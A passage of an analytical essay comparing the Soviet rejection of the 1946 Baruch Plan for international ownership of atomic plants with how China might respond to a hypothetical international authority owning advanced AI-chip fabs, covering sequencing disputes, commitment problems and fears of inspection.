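# Why a technologically lagging power would reject international ownership of production: the Soviet Union in 1946 and China in advanced chips

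## The 1946 plan for international ownership and a comparable authority for AI chips

On 14 June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority own or manage every plant in the world that could produce material for them. The Soviet Union, which was behind but building its own bomb, refused. On 19 June it proposed a draft treaty under which existing bombs would have to be destroyed first. Diplomats argued at the United Nations until 1948 without reaching agreement, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

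Historians call the American proposal the Baruch Plan, after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it. Its central idea was international ownership, in which an international body owns the plants and their output, and runs the plants. Under inspection alone, states keep the plants and outsiders check what goes on inside.

Artificial intelligence has revived interest in the episode. Nic Lewis, a historian at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, asks in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" The most capable AI systems run on chips that only a handful of factories can make, and those factories are the obvious counterpart of the atomic plants. China would be in roughly the Soviet Union's position, behind the leader but well equipped and working to catch up. Whether China would reject international ownership for the same reasons depends on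 why the Soviet Union rejected it and how closely a chip factory resembles a uranium plant.

### Why a bomb had to start with uranium

An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. Very few materials can sustain this reaction. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) told the State Department that uranium was the only natural substance that could, and that they did not expect further discoveries to change this.

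Natural uranium will not explode. More than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction in a bomb, and only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can. In 1946 engineers knew two ways to make bomb material from it. The first is to separate the 235 from the 238 in an enrichment plant, which is hard because the two are chemically the same and differ only slightly in weight. The American enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were huge and used enormous amounts of power. The second is to put natural uranium into a reactor, where neutrons turn some of the 238 into plutonium, a different element that also works in a bomb, and then to extract the plutonium chemically. The Americans did this at Hanford, in Washington state. Thorium, another heavy metal, could also be used to produce bomb material, but only by somebody who already had a fair amount of uranium.

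So a would-be bomb maker needed a uranium mine, then either an enrichment plant or a reactor with an extraction plant beside it. Barnard and his co-authors also understood from geologists that rich ores occurred only under very special conditions, which limited the number of places to watch. They wrote that if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, control would be vastly more difficult.

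### Why the consultants preferred ownership to inspection

The report is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state whose committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, who chaired its panel of five consultants. The consultants included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos during the war, and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell. They began by trying to design an inspection system but concluded unanimously that inspection alone would not work.

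Peaceful and military atomic work use the same plants for most of the process. A reactor that makes heat for a power station also makes plutonium. If states may lawfully run such reactors and have only promised not to build bombs, inspectors have to judge what the operator intends, and keep judging it for years. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant (a kind of enrichment plant) in national hands would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and track where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that able people would take such a job, and thought that inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fail to recognise a new type of plant. They gave most weight to rivalry, because states that compete in building atomic plants suspect each other, and that suspicion gives them a motive to cheat first.

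Under international ownership, inspectors don't have to prove intent. If only an international body, which the consultants named the Atomic Development Authority, may mine uranium, enrich it or run large reactors, then anybody else's mine is a violation, whatever the owner says it is for. The warning comes early, when the mine opens. The authority would also have the best engineers in the field, because it would be doing the work.

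This argument is strong for declared plants but weaker for hidden ones, because someone still has to find a secret mine. The consultants accepted that the authority's geologists would need access to national territory for surveys, and for repeat surveys as knowledge improved. But they claimed that a whole secret programme, from ore to bomb, would be too big to conceal.

The consultants also asked what would happen if a country seized the authority's plants on its soil. They did not think the authority could defend the plants, so they proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations in a "strategic balance". A government that seized its share would then face other governments with similar plants. In principle, this offered the Soviet Union a real benefit, because it would have had dangerous plants on its own territory, perhaps sooner than it could build them. The consultants said openly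 that countries that feared the United States could feel more secure only once they too had such plants within their borders.

Nations would have kept control of radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors, and power reactors that burned "denatured" fuel, which was uranium or plutonium with an additive that was supposed to make it unusable in bombs. The authority would have licensed these. Each kilowatt from a safe reactor would have required about another kilowatt generated in the dangerous plants that made its fuel, so the authority would have produced roughly half of all atomic power.

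Two of the technical assumptions turned out to be wrong. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that denaturing in this sense is not technically possible, although people believed at the time that it was. According to Summerscales, prospectors had found by the 1950s that uranium was much more abundant than expected, which made control of the mines unworkable. The authority might therefore have needed a redesign within ten years even if the Soviet Union had agreed to it. The consultants half expected this, writing that the line between safe and dangerous would move and that an agency unable to redraw it would not deserve confidence.

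### What Baruch added

President Truman named Baruch as American representative on 18 March 1946, two days after the date of the report. Baruch was 75, rich and popular with Congress, and he did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan, as Wu (1972) recounts in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. He kept the international authority but reduced what it would own. Zaidi and Dafoe describe his version as friendlier to business, with private companies doing the mining and refining while the authority owned or managed only what was potentially dangerous to world security.

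Baruch's main addition was punishment. The consultants had relied on early warning, after which other countries would decide what to do. Baruch wanted a list of offences, such as making or possessing an atomic weapon, each with a guaranteed penalty. Penalties would go through the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can veto a substantive decision. Baruch proposed that the veto should not protect a violator. The Soviet Union would have given up its only sure way to stop a hostile majority, while the United States would have kept its bombs until the authority was in place.

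The ownership idea and the veto clause therefore came from different people and had different purposes, and a government could dislike one without disliking the other. This makes it risky to read the Soviet refusal as a rejection of ownership alone. It would also be wrong to attribute the refusal entirely to the veto clause, since in July 1946 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, told a committee that his government could not accept the American proposals either as a whole or in their separate parts.

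### The talks, 1946 to 1948

The negotiations had begun in apparent harmony. On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly voted unanimously to create the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC). Its task, set out in the General Assembly's *Establishment of the UN Atomic Energy Commission* (1946), was to make proposals for the peaceful use of atomic energy, the elimination of atomic weapons and safeguards against violations. The Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky welcomed the decision as the United Nations' first important act for peace, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, *U.N.O. and Atomic Energy*. The commission's members were the states on the Security Council plus Canada, twelve governments in all.

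After Baruch and Gromyko set out their proposals in June, the talks soon stalled, and the Commission turned to its scientists. Their committee reported in the autumn that it saw no scientific reason to think control was technologically infeasible. The Soviet member accepted the report but called its conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because the information behind them, most of which had come from the United States, was incomplete.

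On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved a report that largely followed the American plan, by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko spoke first that day, in English rather than his usual Russian, according to a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. He had taken no part in the debate since 17 December, when he withdrew, saying he needed more time for study. The cablegram *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* described Poland as stalling while Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Britain, France, China and the Netherlands accepted the draft as it stood.

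The vote took place in the Commission, so nobody cast a veto; Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place it in the Security Council. The report still had to go to the Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The Council sent the question back to the Commission in March 1947. The Soviet Union offered twelve amendments, which the Commission did not accept. When a second report came to a vote in September 1947, the Soviet delegate, who had abstained on the first, voted against it.

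In June 1947, the Soviet Union put forward its own control proposals. The Commission's working committee rejected them on 5 April 1948 by 9 votes to 2. The Soviet Union and Ukraine, which had joined the Council that year as Poland left, cast the two dissenting votes. In its resolution, printed in the newspaper article *Soviet Atomic Control Plan Is Rejected* (Papers Past), the majority criticized the proposals for ignoring existing technical knowledge and giving no adequate basis for control. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, confirmed the vote to Parliament two days later (Hansard 1948).

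On 17 May 1948 the Commission told the Security Council, in the *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948), that it had reached an impasse. The vote was again 9 to 2. According to *Efforts Abandoned* (1948) in the Otago Daily Times, Gromyko said that he still thought an agreement possible, "but not on the basis of the American proposals". That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving all three of the Commission's reports. Talks continued without agreement, at the General Assembly's request, until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its bomb.

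### What makes a state a lagging power

A lagging power is a state that is behind the leader in a technology but has its own programme and the means to catch up. Acheson's committee had such a state in mind when it estimated how much the plan's early disclosures might help another country build a bomb. It reckoned that the information might save as much as one year for a country with the industry, scientists and ore to build a bomb in five years, but would save very little for a country on a slower programme. The consultants expected the American lead to shrink greatly within five to twenty years.

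A state with no programme of its own gives up little by joining an international authority. Egypt or Brazil could have gained access to atomic energy through one, and neither was about to build enrichment plants. A lagging power, however, gives up the prospect of having the technology on its own terms. The closer it is to success, the more it gives up, and it knows better than anyone else how close it is. Information from its spies at Los Alamos also helped the Soviet government judge this.

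Being behind is not enough to explain a refusal, because Britain was also behind and voted for the majority report. It too had a bomb project, which it restarted after Hiroshima. By Wu's account, Truman told the British in April 1946 that he would share basic science with them but would not help them build plants. Unlike Britain, the Soviet Union was behind a rival, and expected that rival's friends to outvote it in whatever body ran the plants. China today is much more like the Soviet Union than like Britain in this respect.

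### Fabs, lithography and AI chips

A chip is a piece of silicon with billions of tiny switches, and a fab is a factory that makes chips on round silicon wafers. An AI chip is designed to do a very large number of simple calculations at once, as training and running an AI model requires. A chip with smaller switches can hold more of them and do more calculations with the same amount of electricity. How small the switches can be depends heavily on lithography, the step in which a machine prints the circuit pattern on the wafer with light. Deep ultraviolet lithography (DUV) is the older kind, and its most advanced machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer lines in one pass. A fab can partly make up the difference with DUV by printing a layer in several passes, but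 this takes more time and usually produces more faulty chips. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV machines commercially.

The chip supply chain thus has a narrow point, but at a different stage from the atomic one. Silicon comes from sand, so at the level of raw materials, chips are very nearly the case the consultants of 1946 were glad not to face, in which something dangerous can be made from a material as common as clay. The opening of a mine would not give warning, so control would have to rest on the fabs and the machines inside them.

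### The chip authority

The body whose chances with China are in question is hypothetical. Call it the chip authority, and suppose the following:

- It owns and runs all plants that make advanced AI chips.
- It allots the output among its members by quota, meaning a fixed share for each.
- It may inspect members' territory for hidden plants.
- It decides by majority, and no member has a veto.
- Ordinary chips, for cars, telephones, washing machines and so on, stay in national and private hands.
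- Its founding comes while China has no EUV machines in production use.

The last condition matters most for the comparison because it puts China where the Soviet Union was in 1946, with a serious programme but without the decisive plant. If China already had EUV production, the closer parallel would be a negotiation between two nuclear powers, and China's reasons for joining or refusing would change.

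A treaty would have to settle some points that the design leaves vague. It would have to define "advanced" and revise the definition as chips improved, just as the line between safe and dangerous atomic work would have had to change. AI chips also need fast memory, which usually comes from other fabs, and the treaty would have to specify whether the authority covers those too. The authority as described does not include the companies that build lithography machines, though it could hardly look for hidden fabs without knowing where every EUV machine went.

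Most of the familiar proposals for international control of AI chips would let companies and states keep their fabs. Governments would keep a register of chips, inspect data centres, or cap the amount of computing that anyone may use to train a model. The chip authority applies the 1946 design to another industry and is not copied from any earlier proposal for international ownership of fabs, though such proposals may exist. A government might well accept a register or a cap but refuse to hand over a factory, so evidence about how states respond to the milder schemes only partly applies to the chip authority.

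### Where chips differ from bombs

Zaidi and Dafoe list several ways in which atomic energy is a poor guide to AI. They also warn that 1946 is a single case, and that historians have had much less material on the Soviet side than on the American. Their list concerns AI in general, and on two of its points a chip plant is more like a uranium plant than AI as a whole is. They point out that AI is easier to enter than atomic energy was, and that knowledge of it is more public. That is true of writing AI software but much less true of running an advanced fab, which costs billions of dollars and depends on craft knowledge that companies guard closely.

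The two cases still differ in who owns the facilities. States controlled and funded atomic energy in its first decades, so an American president with the support of Congress could in principle have handed over Oak Ridge and Hanford. Advanced fabs belong to companies with shareholders, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. The consultants of 1946 already considered compensation for ore reserves a hard question. Buying out the leading chipmakers would be a far larger transaction and would need the consent of several governments besides those of the United States and China.

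AI chips already have a vast civilian market, whereas in 1946 nobody had built an atomic power station and the technology's economic value was only a forecast. Members would therefore compete harder over a quota of chips than they would have over a quota of reactor fuel, and a member that thought its share too small would feel the loss at once in its civilian industry as well as its armed forces. This demand could also help an authority, because a guaranteed supply of the best chips is a much better incentive to join than anything Baruch could offer.

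Chips also go out of date quickly. Half of a stock of plutonium remains after 24,000 years, and material from 1946 would still work in a bomb, but an AI chip falls behind its successors within a few years. The chip authority would have to keep designing processes and building fabs just to stay ahead of a secret or breakaway competitor, and chips that a member had hoarded before joining would matter less each year. The lagging side would have to keep catching up, whereas the Soviet Union had what it most needed once it had a working bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the value of further nuclear weapons levels off when a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, and they see no such plateau for AI. A country that took five years to match today's best chips would still be behind if the leader had kept improving its own.

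## The Soviet proposal to destroy the bombs before setting up controls

Gromyko answered Baruch on 19 June 1946 with a text three pages long, his *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). It had eight articles, and the first did most of the work. Every party would promise:

- never to use atomic weapons, in any circumstances
- not to make or store them
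- to destroy, within three months of the treaty's entry into force, "all stocks of atomic energy weapons whether in a finished or unfinished condition"

Article 2 declared any breach a most serious crime against humanity, and Article 3 gave governments six months to pass laws punishing violators severely. The treaty would last indefinitely, and any state could join. Under Article 6, it would take effect only after the Security Council had approved it and half the signatories had ratified it, including all five permanent members. The three months for destroying the bombs therefore could not begin until the United States had ratified. Article 7 declared the treaty binding on every state, including those outside the United Nations.

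The draft provided for no inspectors and named nobody to count the bombs or watch their destruction. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation at the talks, wrote in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986) that punishment by national law left each state to police itself, which was the very opposite of international inspection. The draft also placed no limits on the plants, so a country could go on enriching uranium and making plutonium as long as it didn't put either into a weapon.

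Gromyko also made some provision for control. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, he proposed two committees, one on exchanging scientific information and the other on preventing harmful uses. But his proposal only gave each committee a subject to study, while it set a deadline for destroying the bombs.

### The American order of steps

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* fixed only part of the order in which its plan would be carried out. It insisted that the authority start with raw materials, since the authority could not recognise a secret mine until it knew where the uranium was. It left to negotiation the timing of the remaining steps, which included handing over Oak Ridge and Hanford, the laboratory at Los Alamos, the stocks of bomb material and the bombs. According to the report, the schedule might decide whether governments accepted the plan, but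 would not affect whether the plan worked.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report also proposed releasing American secrets in stages. The United States would share a limited amount of theory during the UN talks, because the other delegates needed it to understand the discussion. It would share more once the authority existed and was ready to begin a particular job. Information about weapons could wait until the authority took up weapons research, possibly quite late.

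Baruch said in his speech of 14 June that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after a system of control, including punishments, had been agreed and "put into effective operation". The authority would also have to wait until then for full information on how to produce atomic energy. Baruch gave no dates. The authority's charter would specify either the stages or a way of moving from one to the next. Goldschmidt thought that the transition could have taken years, and that foreign staff would have entered the Soviet Union long before the Americans had to give up any bombs.

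The consultants openly said that this suited the United States because the main plants would still be on American soil during the transition. If the plan broke down, they wrote, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". They meant this to reassure Americans, but the State Department published the report in March 1946, so Soviet officials could read it too.

### What each side would hold if the process stopped

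The American stockpile was tiny. Goldschmidt put it at about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and two dozen in mid-1948. Official counts, which the historian David Alan Rosenberg published in 1982 after they were declassified, are higher: 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The Americans stored these weapons as parts and would have had to assemble them before use, so Gromyko's phrase "unfinished condition" may have had more practical meaning than it seems.

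The table shows what would remain if either side walked away after each step. The American sequence follows the consultants and Goldschmidt, but it is only the most likely version because the timing of the later steps was open.

| Last step completed | United States holds | Soviet Union holds |
|---|---|---|
| American order, 1: charter ratified, first theory disclosed | All its bombs, plants and material, and nearly all its know-how | Its own programme, the secrecy of its ore and sites, and some American theory |
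| American order, 2: uranium surveyed, authority controls the mines | The same bombs and plants, and knowledge of Soviet ore | No bombs, no secret ore, and a programme that depends on the authority for uranium |
| American order, 3: know-how and plants transferred | Its bombs, and authority plants on its soil that it could seize | No bombs, but possibly authority plants on its soil and people trained to run them |
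| American order, 4: bombs disposed of | No bombs, and plants it could seize | No bombs, and plants it could seize |
| Soviet order, 1: convention in force | Its bombs, which it has promised not to use, and its plants and know-how | Its army, its secrecy, and a programme that it has promised not to use for weapons |
| Soviet order, 2: three months later | No bombs if it complied, but the plants, material and know-how to make more | Everything it held before, with no outsider entitled to check |
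| Soviet order, 3: six months later | The same, and a criminal law | The same, and a criminal law |
| Soviet order, 4: inspection begins (added in 1947) | National plants open to periodic inspection | National mines and plants open to periodic inspection |

Each side's proposed order would have put the other in its worst position at the second step, but the Soviet Union's would have been worse. The United States would have lost its bombs but kept what it needed to replace them. Baruch estimated that a country that seized a working plant might produce a bomb within twelve months, and sooner with secret preparation. The Americans, who had already built bombs and had material in hand, would presumably have been faster. Once the Soviet Union had shown its deposits to foreign geologists, it could never make them secret again.

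But during those months the United States would have had no way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

### The commitment problem

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one cannot be sure the other will keep its promise once the balance of advantage has changed. The standard account is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which James Fearon asks why states fight when war harms both sides and some settlement would usually leave both better off. Part of his answer is that states bluff about their strength. But he shows that bargaining can also fail when neither side hides anything, because no government above them can enforce their agreements.

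One of Fearon's cases fits 1946 closely. Sometimes two states bargain over something that is itself a source of power, so the state that gives it up will be weaker in the next round. He uses the Soviet demands on Finland in 1939 as an example. The territory was small, but the Finns feared that ceding it would leave them less able to resist the next demand. Handing over its bombs or a map of its uranium would likewise weaken a state in later bargaining.

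Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argues more generally that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than everything the two sides would gain by settling, so large, rapid shifts are dangerous. If one side is about to become much stronger, the other could in principle accept this in return for enough compensation. But the rising side can only hand over what it has now, and the other has little reason to trust a promise of more later, when the rising side will be strong enough to break it.

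Both authors are writing about war, whereas the alternative in 1946 was an arms race. Their reasoning carries over if the value of having no agreement takes the place of the value of fighting. A calculation much simpler than their models gives some idea of how it works. Let A be what a state gets from a completed agreement, N what it has with no agreement, and S what it has if it goes first and the other side then stops. Going first is worthwhile only if the chance that the other side continues is at least

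(N − S) / (A − S).

With invented values of A = 60, N = 40 and S = 20, the Soviet Union would need a 50 per cent chance that the Americans would follow through. The United States benefited from its monopoly, so its invented values are A = 80, N = 70 and S = 30. It would need an 80 per cent chance that the Soviets would follow through before destroying its bombs first. Redesigning the Soviet Union's first step so that being stranded left it with 35 rather than 20 would lower its required chance from 50 to 20 per cent.

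These figures treat the chance of continuing as given, but the commitment problem means that it would have changed as the plan proceeded. Once the United States had the uranium survey and still had the bombs, stopping would have been more attractive to it than before. Stopping would also have become more attractive to a Soviet government that had watched the last American bomb destroyed and had yet to admit an inspector. Even a government that was sincere when it signed might have behaved differently two years later, possibly under different leaders.

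Gromyko wanted the American stockpile destroyed within three months, which would have been the kind of rapid shift that Powell describes. The American schedule gave the United States more time, but it put the steps that were hardest for the Soviet Union near the beginning.

### Wallace and the two cards

In a letter to Truman on 23 July 1946, Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce and a former vice-president, made the Soviet case better than Gromyko did. In the letter, reprinted in abridged form as *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, he asked Truman to imagine that only Russia had the bomb. He listed American bomb tests, long-range bombers and foreign air bases as things any Soviet planner would notice.

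Wallace criticized the order of steps in the Baruch Plan. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were that the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The American position was far stronger, with bombs, factories, aircraft and bases. Yet Washington wanted Moscow to give up both advantages at once, after which the Americans would decide whether to continue. Wallace thought that Americans in that position would have done what the Russians were doing, which was to put in a counterproposal for the record and work hard on a bomb. He wanted a treaty with "a definite sequence of events".

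*Wallace Again*, a press report, says the Commerce Department published the letter on 18 September, when it seemed likely to leak. Truman asked for Wallace's resignation soon afterwards. Baruch protested that Wallace had misunderstood the plan. He had a point about the wording, because the charter was supposed to govern the stages and the United States would not have decided alone. But a charter could leave much to judgement. If a stage ended when control was "effective", somebody had to decide when that was, and the government that still had the bombs could refuse to agree.

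I would give Wallace's second card more weight than his first, but it was probably a poor one because the Soviet programme was short of uranium in 1946.

A survey would have shown the Americans how weak the Soviet Union was, and a government has at least as much reason to hide a weakness as a strength.

### The American reply

Baruch had answered the Soviet draft before Gromyko presented it. On 14 June he said that nobody would have faith in a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb, because governments had tried simple renunciation before and it had failed. The draft's preamble helped his argument by citing the ban on poison gas as a precedent. The Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) reported the objection that great stocks of gas had been available before and during the war, and that there was little reason to expect more from a bare prohibition of atomic weapons.

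The ban was also lopsided, because it applied to every country but only the United States had bombs to destroy. Goldschmidt, who was no partisan of the American plan, called it "tantamount to an American unilateral disarmament" with nothing in return and no means of checking compliance. The United States was sending its soldiers home and relying on the bomb to offset the large Soviet army in Europe, so destroying the bombs first would have removed the counterweight to that army. Even Wallace assumed in his letter that the Red Army could promptly occupy the continent.

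American officials also doubted Gromyko's motives. Walter Bedell Smith, the ambassador in Moscow, called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in a telegram of 26 June, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946). He described it as a bid for moral leadership that obscured the basic issue, inspection. He doubted that refuting it logically would be enough, and suggested that Washington offer to discuss every kind of weapon, provided the talks led to unhampered inspection of military sites and factories. A State Department colleague agreed about inspection but worried that so broad an offer might itself obscure the issue.

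The Americans could also cite the Commission's mandate, which grew out of a proposal the Soviet foreign minister had joined in December 1945. The mandate called for work in separate stages, each building the confidence needed for the next. This was a good argument against immediate destruction but a weaker response to the complaint about dates, since a staged process can also have a timetable.

Gromyko gave his fullest rebuttal two years later, in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He said that states might break a ban, but they might break any treaty, and they signed treaties anyway. He also argued that states had to decide what controls were for before setting them up. His argument does not really answer the American point. If a state breaks a trade treaty, its partner can retaliate in kind, but a country that has destroyed its bombs may learn of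 a violation too late.

### From prohibition first to simultaneous conventions

On 30 December 1946 Gromyko was still asking for an early convention on prohibition alone, while the majority wanted a single treaty covering both the ban and control, according to Columbia Journalism School's press account. The Soviet position moved in 1947, when he proposed an amendment under which inspection of all existing plants making nuclear fuel would begin as soon as the convention or conventions took effect. He told the Security Council that he had also accepted two changes from other delegations. One would set up the control agency before inspection began, and the other would open mines and fuel plants to inspection at the same time.

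This reversed the American order. The United States wanted to start with ore, which would have required letting foreigners search the Soviet interior. In early 1947 the only industrial plants making bomb material were American, so starting with plants would have put inspectors at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Gromyko complained that the Baruch Plan had a detailed programme for raw materials but did not specify when control would reach the plants. American delegates replied that stages were a separate question for later, and he said they would not tell him when they would address it.

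In June 1947 the Soviet Union added proposals for periodic inspection of nationally owned plants. These still relied on two treaties, one on prohibition and a control convention that followed from it. In June 1948 Gromyko said that there was no sense in talking about control unless prohibition came first.

On 2 October 1948 the Soviet delegation asked the General Assembly to have two conventions drafted, one prohibiting atomic weapons and one establishing international control. States would sign both and bring them into operation at the same time. On paper, this gave up the demand that the bombs be destroyed first, which had divided the two sides since 1946.

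The Assembly nevertheless endorsed the majority's plan on 4 November. It also asked the six governments that had sponsored the original Commission to look for a basis for agreement, as a UN record of their later talks shows. In those talks the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, presented a new draft resolution of February 1949 together with the proposals of June 1947, so the content of the control convention had not changed. The Soviet Union was offering to start inspection on the same day as the ban, but it was the same kind of inspection that the majority had already rejected as inadequate.

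If the commitments to destroy the bombs and to set up controls had been signed at the same time, they still would not have been carried out at the same time. A government can dismantle a few dozen bombs in weeks, but an international agency has to recruit staff, agree on procedures, find the plants and gain entry to them, and a reluctant host can delay it at every step. Unless the treaty tied the destruction of particular bombs to particular inspection results, the United States would have finished its part first. The Berlin blockade, which had begun in June, made it less willing than ever to take that risk.

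The objection to the American sequence was sound, but there is good reason to doubt that a fairer one would have rescued the talks, since Stalin might well have refused that too. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, describes Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, as following the negotiations closely but not necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's conclusion, decades later, that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the American administration had also lost whatever hope it had by the middle of 1946.

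### The order of steps for a chip authority

A sequence modelled on the American one would begin with each member of the chip authority declaring its fabs, lithography machines and stocks of AI chips, which inspectors would then check. The United States and its partners would give up relatively little, because the location of their leading fabs is public. China would have to reveal how far its own lithography work had progressed and how many machines and chips it had stored. These are close to Wallace's two cards, and China would have to show them while the leader's fabs and data centres ran as before.

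If China made a proposal like Gromyko's, it would demand that the leader give up its existing advantage first. The closest equivalent to the bomb stockpile is the AI chips already installed in data centres. The 1946 stockpile was nine weapons in government custody, whereas AI chips number in the millions, belong mostly to companies, and do civilian work every day. Destroying them would be enormously expensive, and counting them would take a lot of work even with the owners' help.

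Destroying the chips would also leave part of the leader's advantage in place, because the leader would keep much of what the chips had already produced. Destroying an unused bomb removes its whole effect. But a chip that has run for two years may have helped to train an AI model, and the model remains after the chip is destroyed. Its owner can copy it onto ordinary storage.

Know-how is harder still to return. The consultants of 1946 distinguished the American monopoly of knowledge from the monopoly of plants, and expected the United States to lose both. In chipmaking, engineers who have learned to run a process with few faulty chips hold much of the knowledge. If Chinese engineers worked in the authority's fabs for three years and the authority then collapsed, China would keep what they had learned, which is the one gain that nobody could take back. The leader would therefore want to admit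 Chinese engineers late in the process, and China would want them admitted early.

Fabs are easier to recover than skill, at least in part. They need spare parts, chemicals and regular service, much of it from foreign suppliers, and the chip authority assumed here does not own the companies that make lithography machines. If China seized a fab on its soil, those suppliers could stop supplying and servicing it, and output would probably fall. An early transfer of a plant is therefore less dangerous for the leader than an early transfer of skill, but it also gives China a weaker guarantee than an enrichment plant would have given the Soviet Union.

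The problem is easier with chips than it was with bombs in 1946, because chips become outdated within a few years. An authority that controlled all new production would gradually make the old stock less important without anyone destroying it. China might then care less about the chips already installed than about when the authority took over the leader's newest fabs. The date of that takeover would matter more to China than a date did to Gromyko. If the leader kept those fabs for five years while the authority proved itself, the leader could build and use another generation of chips before having to share any.

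## Foreign inspectors on Soviet soil

Soviet officials had three reasons to fear the foreign inspectors whom the American plan would have sent in early. The inspectors might find targets for American bombers or learn how far the Soviet bomb project had progressed, and their presence might weaken the government's hold on its own people.

These fears would have faded under different conditions, though accounts of the refusal often treat them as one. A map of targets loses much of its value once the other side has no atomic bombs to drop on them. Secrecy about a bomb project matters less after a successful test. A government afraid of its own people has reason to keep foreigners out in either case.

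### Targets for American bombers

At the General Assembly in the autumn of 1948, Vyshinsky added a strategic objection to his legal and economic ones. The majority's plan would require the Soviet Union to tell the control agency where its heavy industry and arms factories were. He assumed UN inspectors would pass everything to American commanders, who would then have "a complete map of military objectives within the Soviet Union". The Yugoslav delegate agreed, although Stalin had broken with Yugoslavia that summer. According to the United Nations' *157th plenary meeting* (1948), the delegate said an agency with such power over mining and processing would become "a vast international espionage centre".

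The threat from bombers was real. American B-29s had moved to England in July, during the Berlin blockade, though these aircraft could not yet carry atomic bombs. In November, Vyshinsky cited an American general on plans to send atomic bombers into Russia from British bases, according to the press report *U.S.A. Accused of Preparing a “Pearl Harbour” for the Soviet Union*. American air planners had begun listing targets as soon as the war ended, and a list from September 1945 named 66 Soviet cities.

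The planners could already find Moscow and Leningrad, but they knew much less about individual factories. They relied heavily on wartime German aerial photographs, captured maps, and the accounts of prisoners of war who had returned from Soviet camps. The photographs showed little beyond the Urals, and the Soviet government had moved many factories east in 1941. So Vyshinsky had a point, because inspectors would have helped a good deal in planning attacks on particular plants, though little in planning attacks on large cities. A country with only 50 bombs had to choose its targets carefully.

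Goldschmidt also thought that the Soviet Union was relying on the secrecy of its military and industrial sites as protection against atomic attack.

### The progress of the Soviet bomb

The first Soviet reactor started working in the last week of December 1946, a few days before the Commission voted on its first report. The diplomats and scientists at the talks did not know this. Goldschmidt points out that the Soviet project, like the American one, took less than three years to get from its first reactor to its first explosion. He and his colleagues suspected that the Soviet delegates were playing for time, but did not realise how near the Soviet Union was to a test. Most scientific experts had estimated that it would need three to six years, and governments had disbelieved the estimates or forgotten them.

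An inspector who saw the first Soviet plutonium plant could have estimated its output from its size and power, and from that roughly when a bomb would be ready. American officials would have learned that the project was serious, that the Soviet Union still had no bomb, and about how long the United States could threaten an attack without fear of atomic retaliation.

No Soviet delegate could voice this fear in public without admitting that there was something to hide, so the evidence for it is mostly circumstantial.

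### A closed society

In *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* (1948), the sociologist Edward Shils put more weight on Soviet leaders' fear of their own public. The leaders told their people that life at home was better than anywhere else. The war had endangered this claim by sending millions of soldiers abroad, and the leadership responded with an energetic campaign against Western influence. Inspectors would have looked around with some independence and taken home what they learned, and Soviet citizens might have learned from them too. Shils thought the leaders' fear of unrest mattered more than any actual danger of it.

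Soviet law at the time supports him. In February 1947 the government banned marriages between Soviet citizens and foreigners. On 9 June, two days before Gromyko presented his proposals for international inspection, a new decree set long labour-camp sentences for revealing state secrets.

Shils was writing as an outsider, however, and he made at least one large mistake. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, as the Wilson Center notes, but Shils argued that Soviet leaders did not understand the bomb's importance and treated it as a relatively minor matter. His account of what Soviet leaders privately feared therefore needs other evidence, and the decrees supply only some of it.

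### The trade-off between transparency and security

Inspection thorough enough to prove that a country is keeping an agreement may also show an enemy how to attack that country. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models this transparency-security trade-off as a bargain between two states. State B could arm in secret, and state A wants to make sure it doesn't. If B stays closed, A can monitor it only with its own spies and cameras. If B admits inspectors, A is more likely to catch it cheating, but may also learn things that would help A in a war or an arms race.

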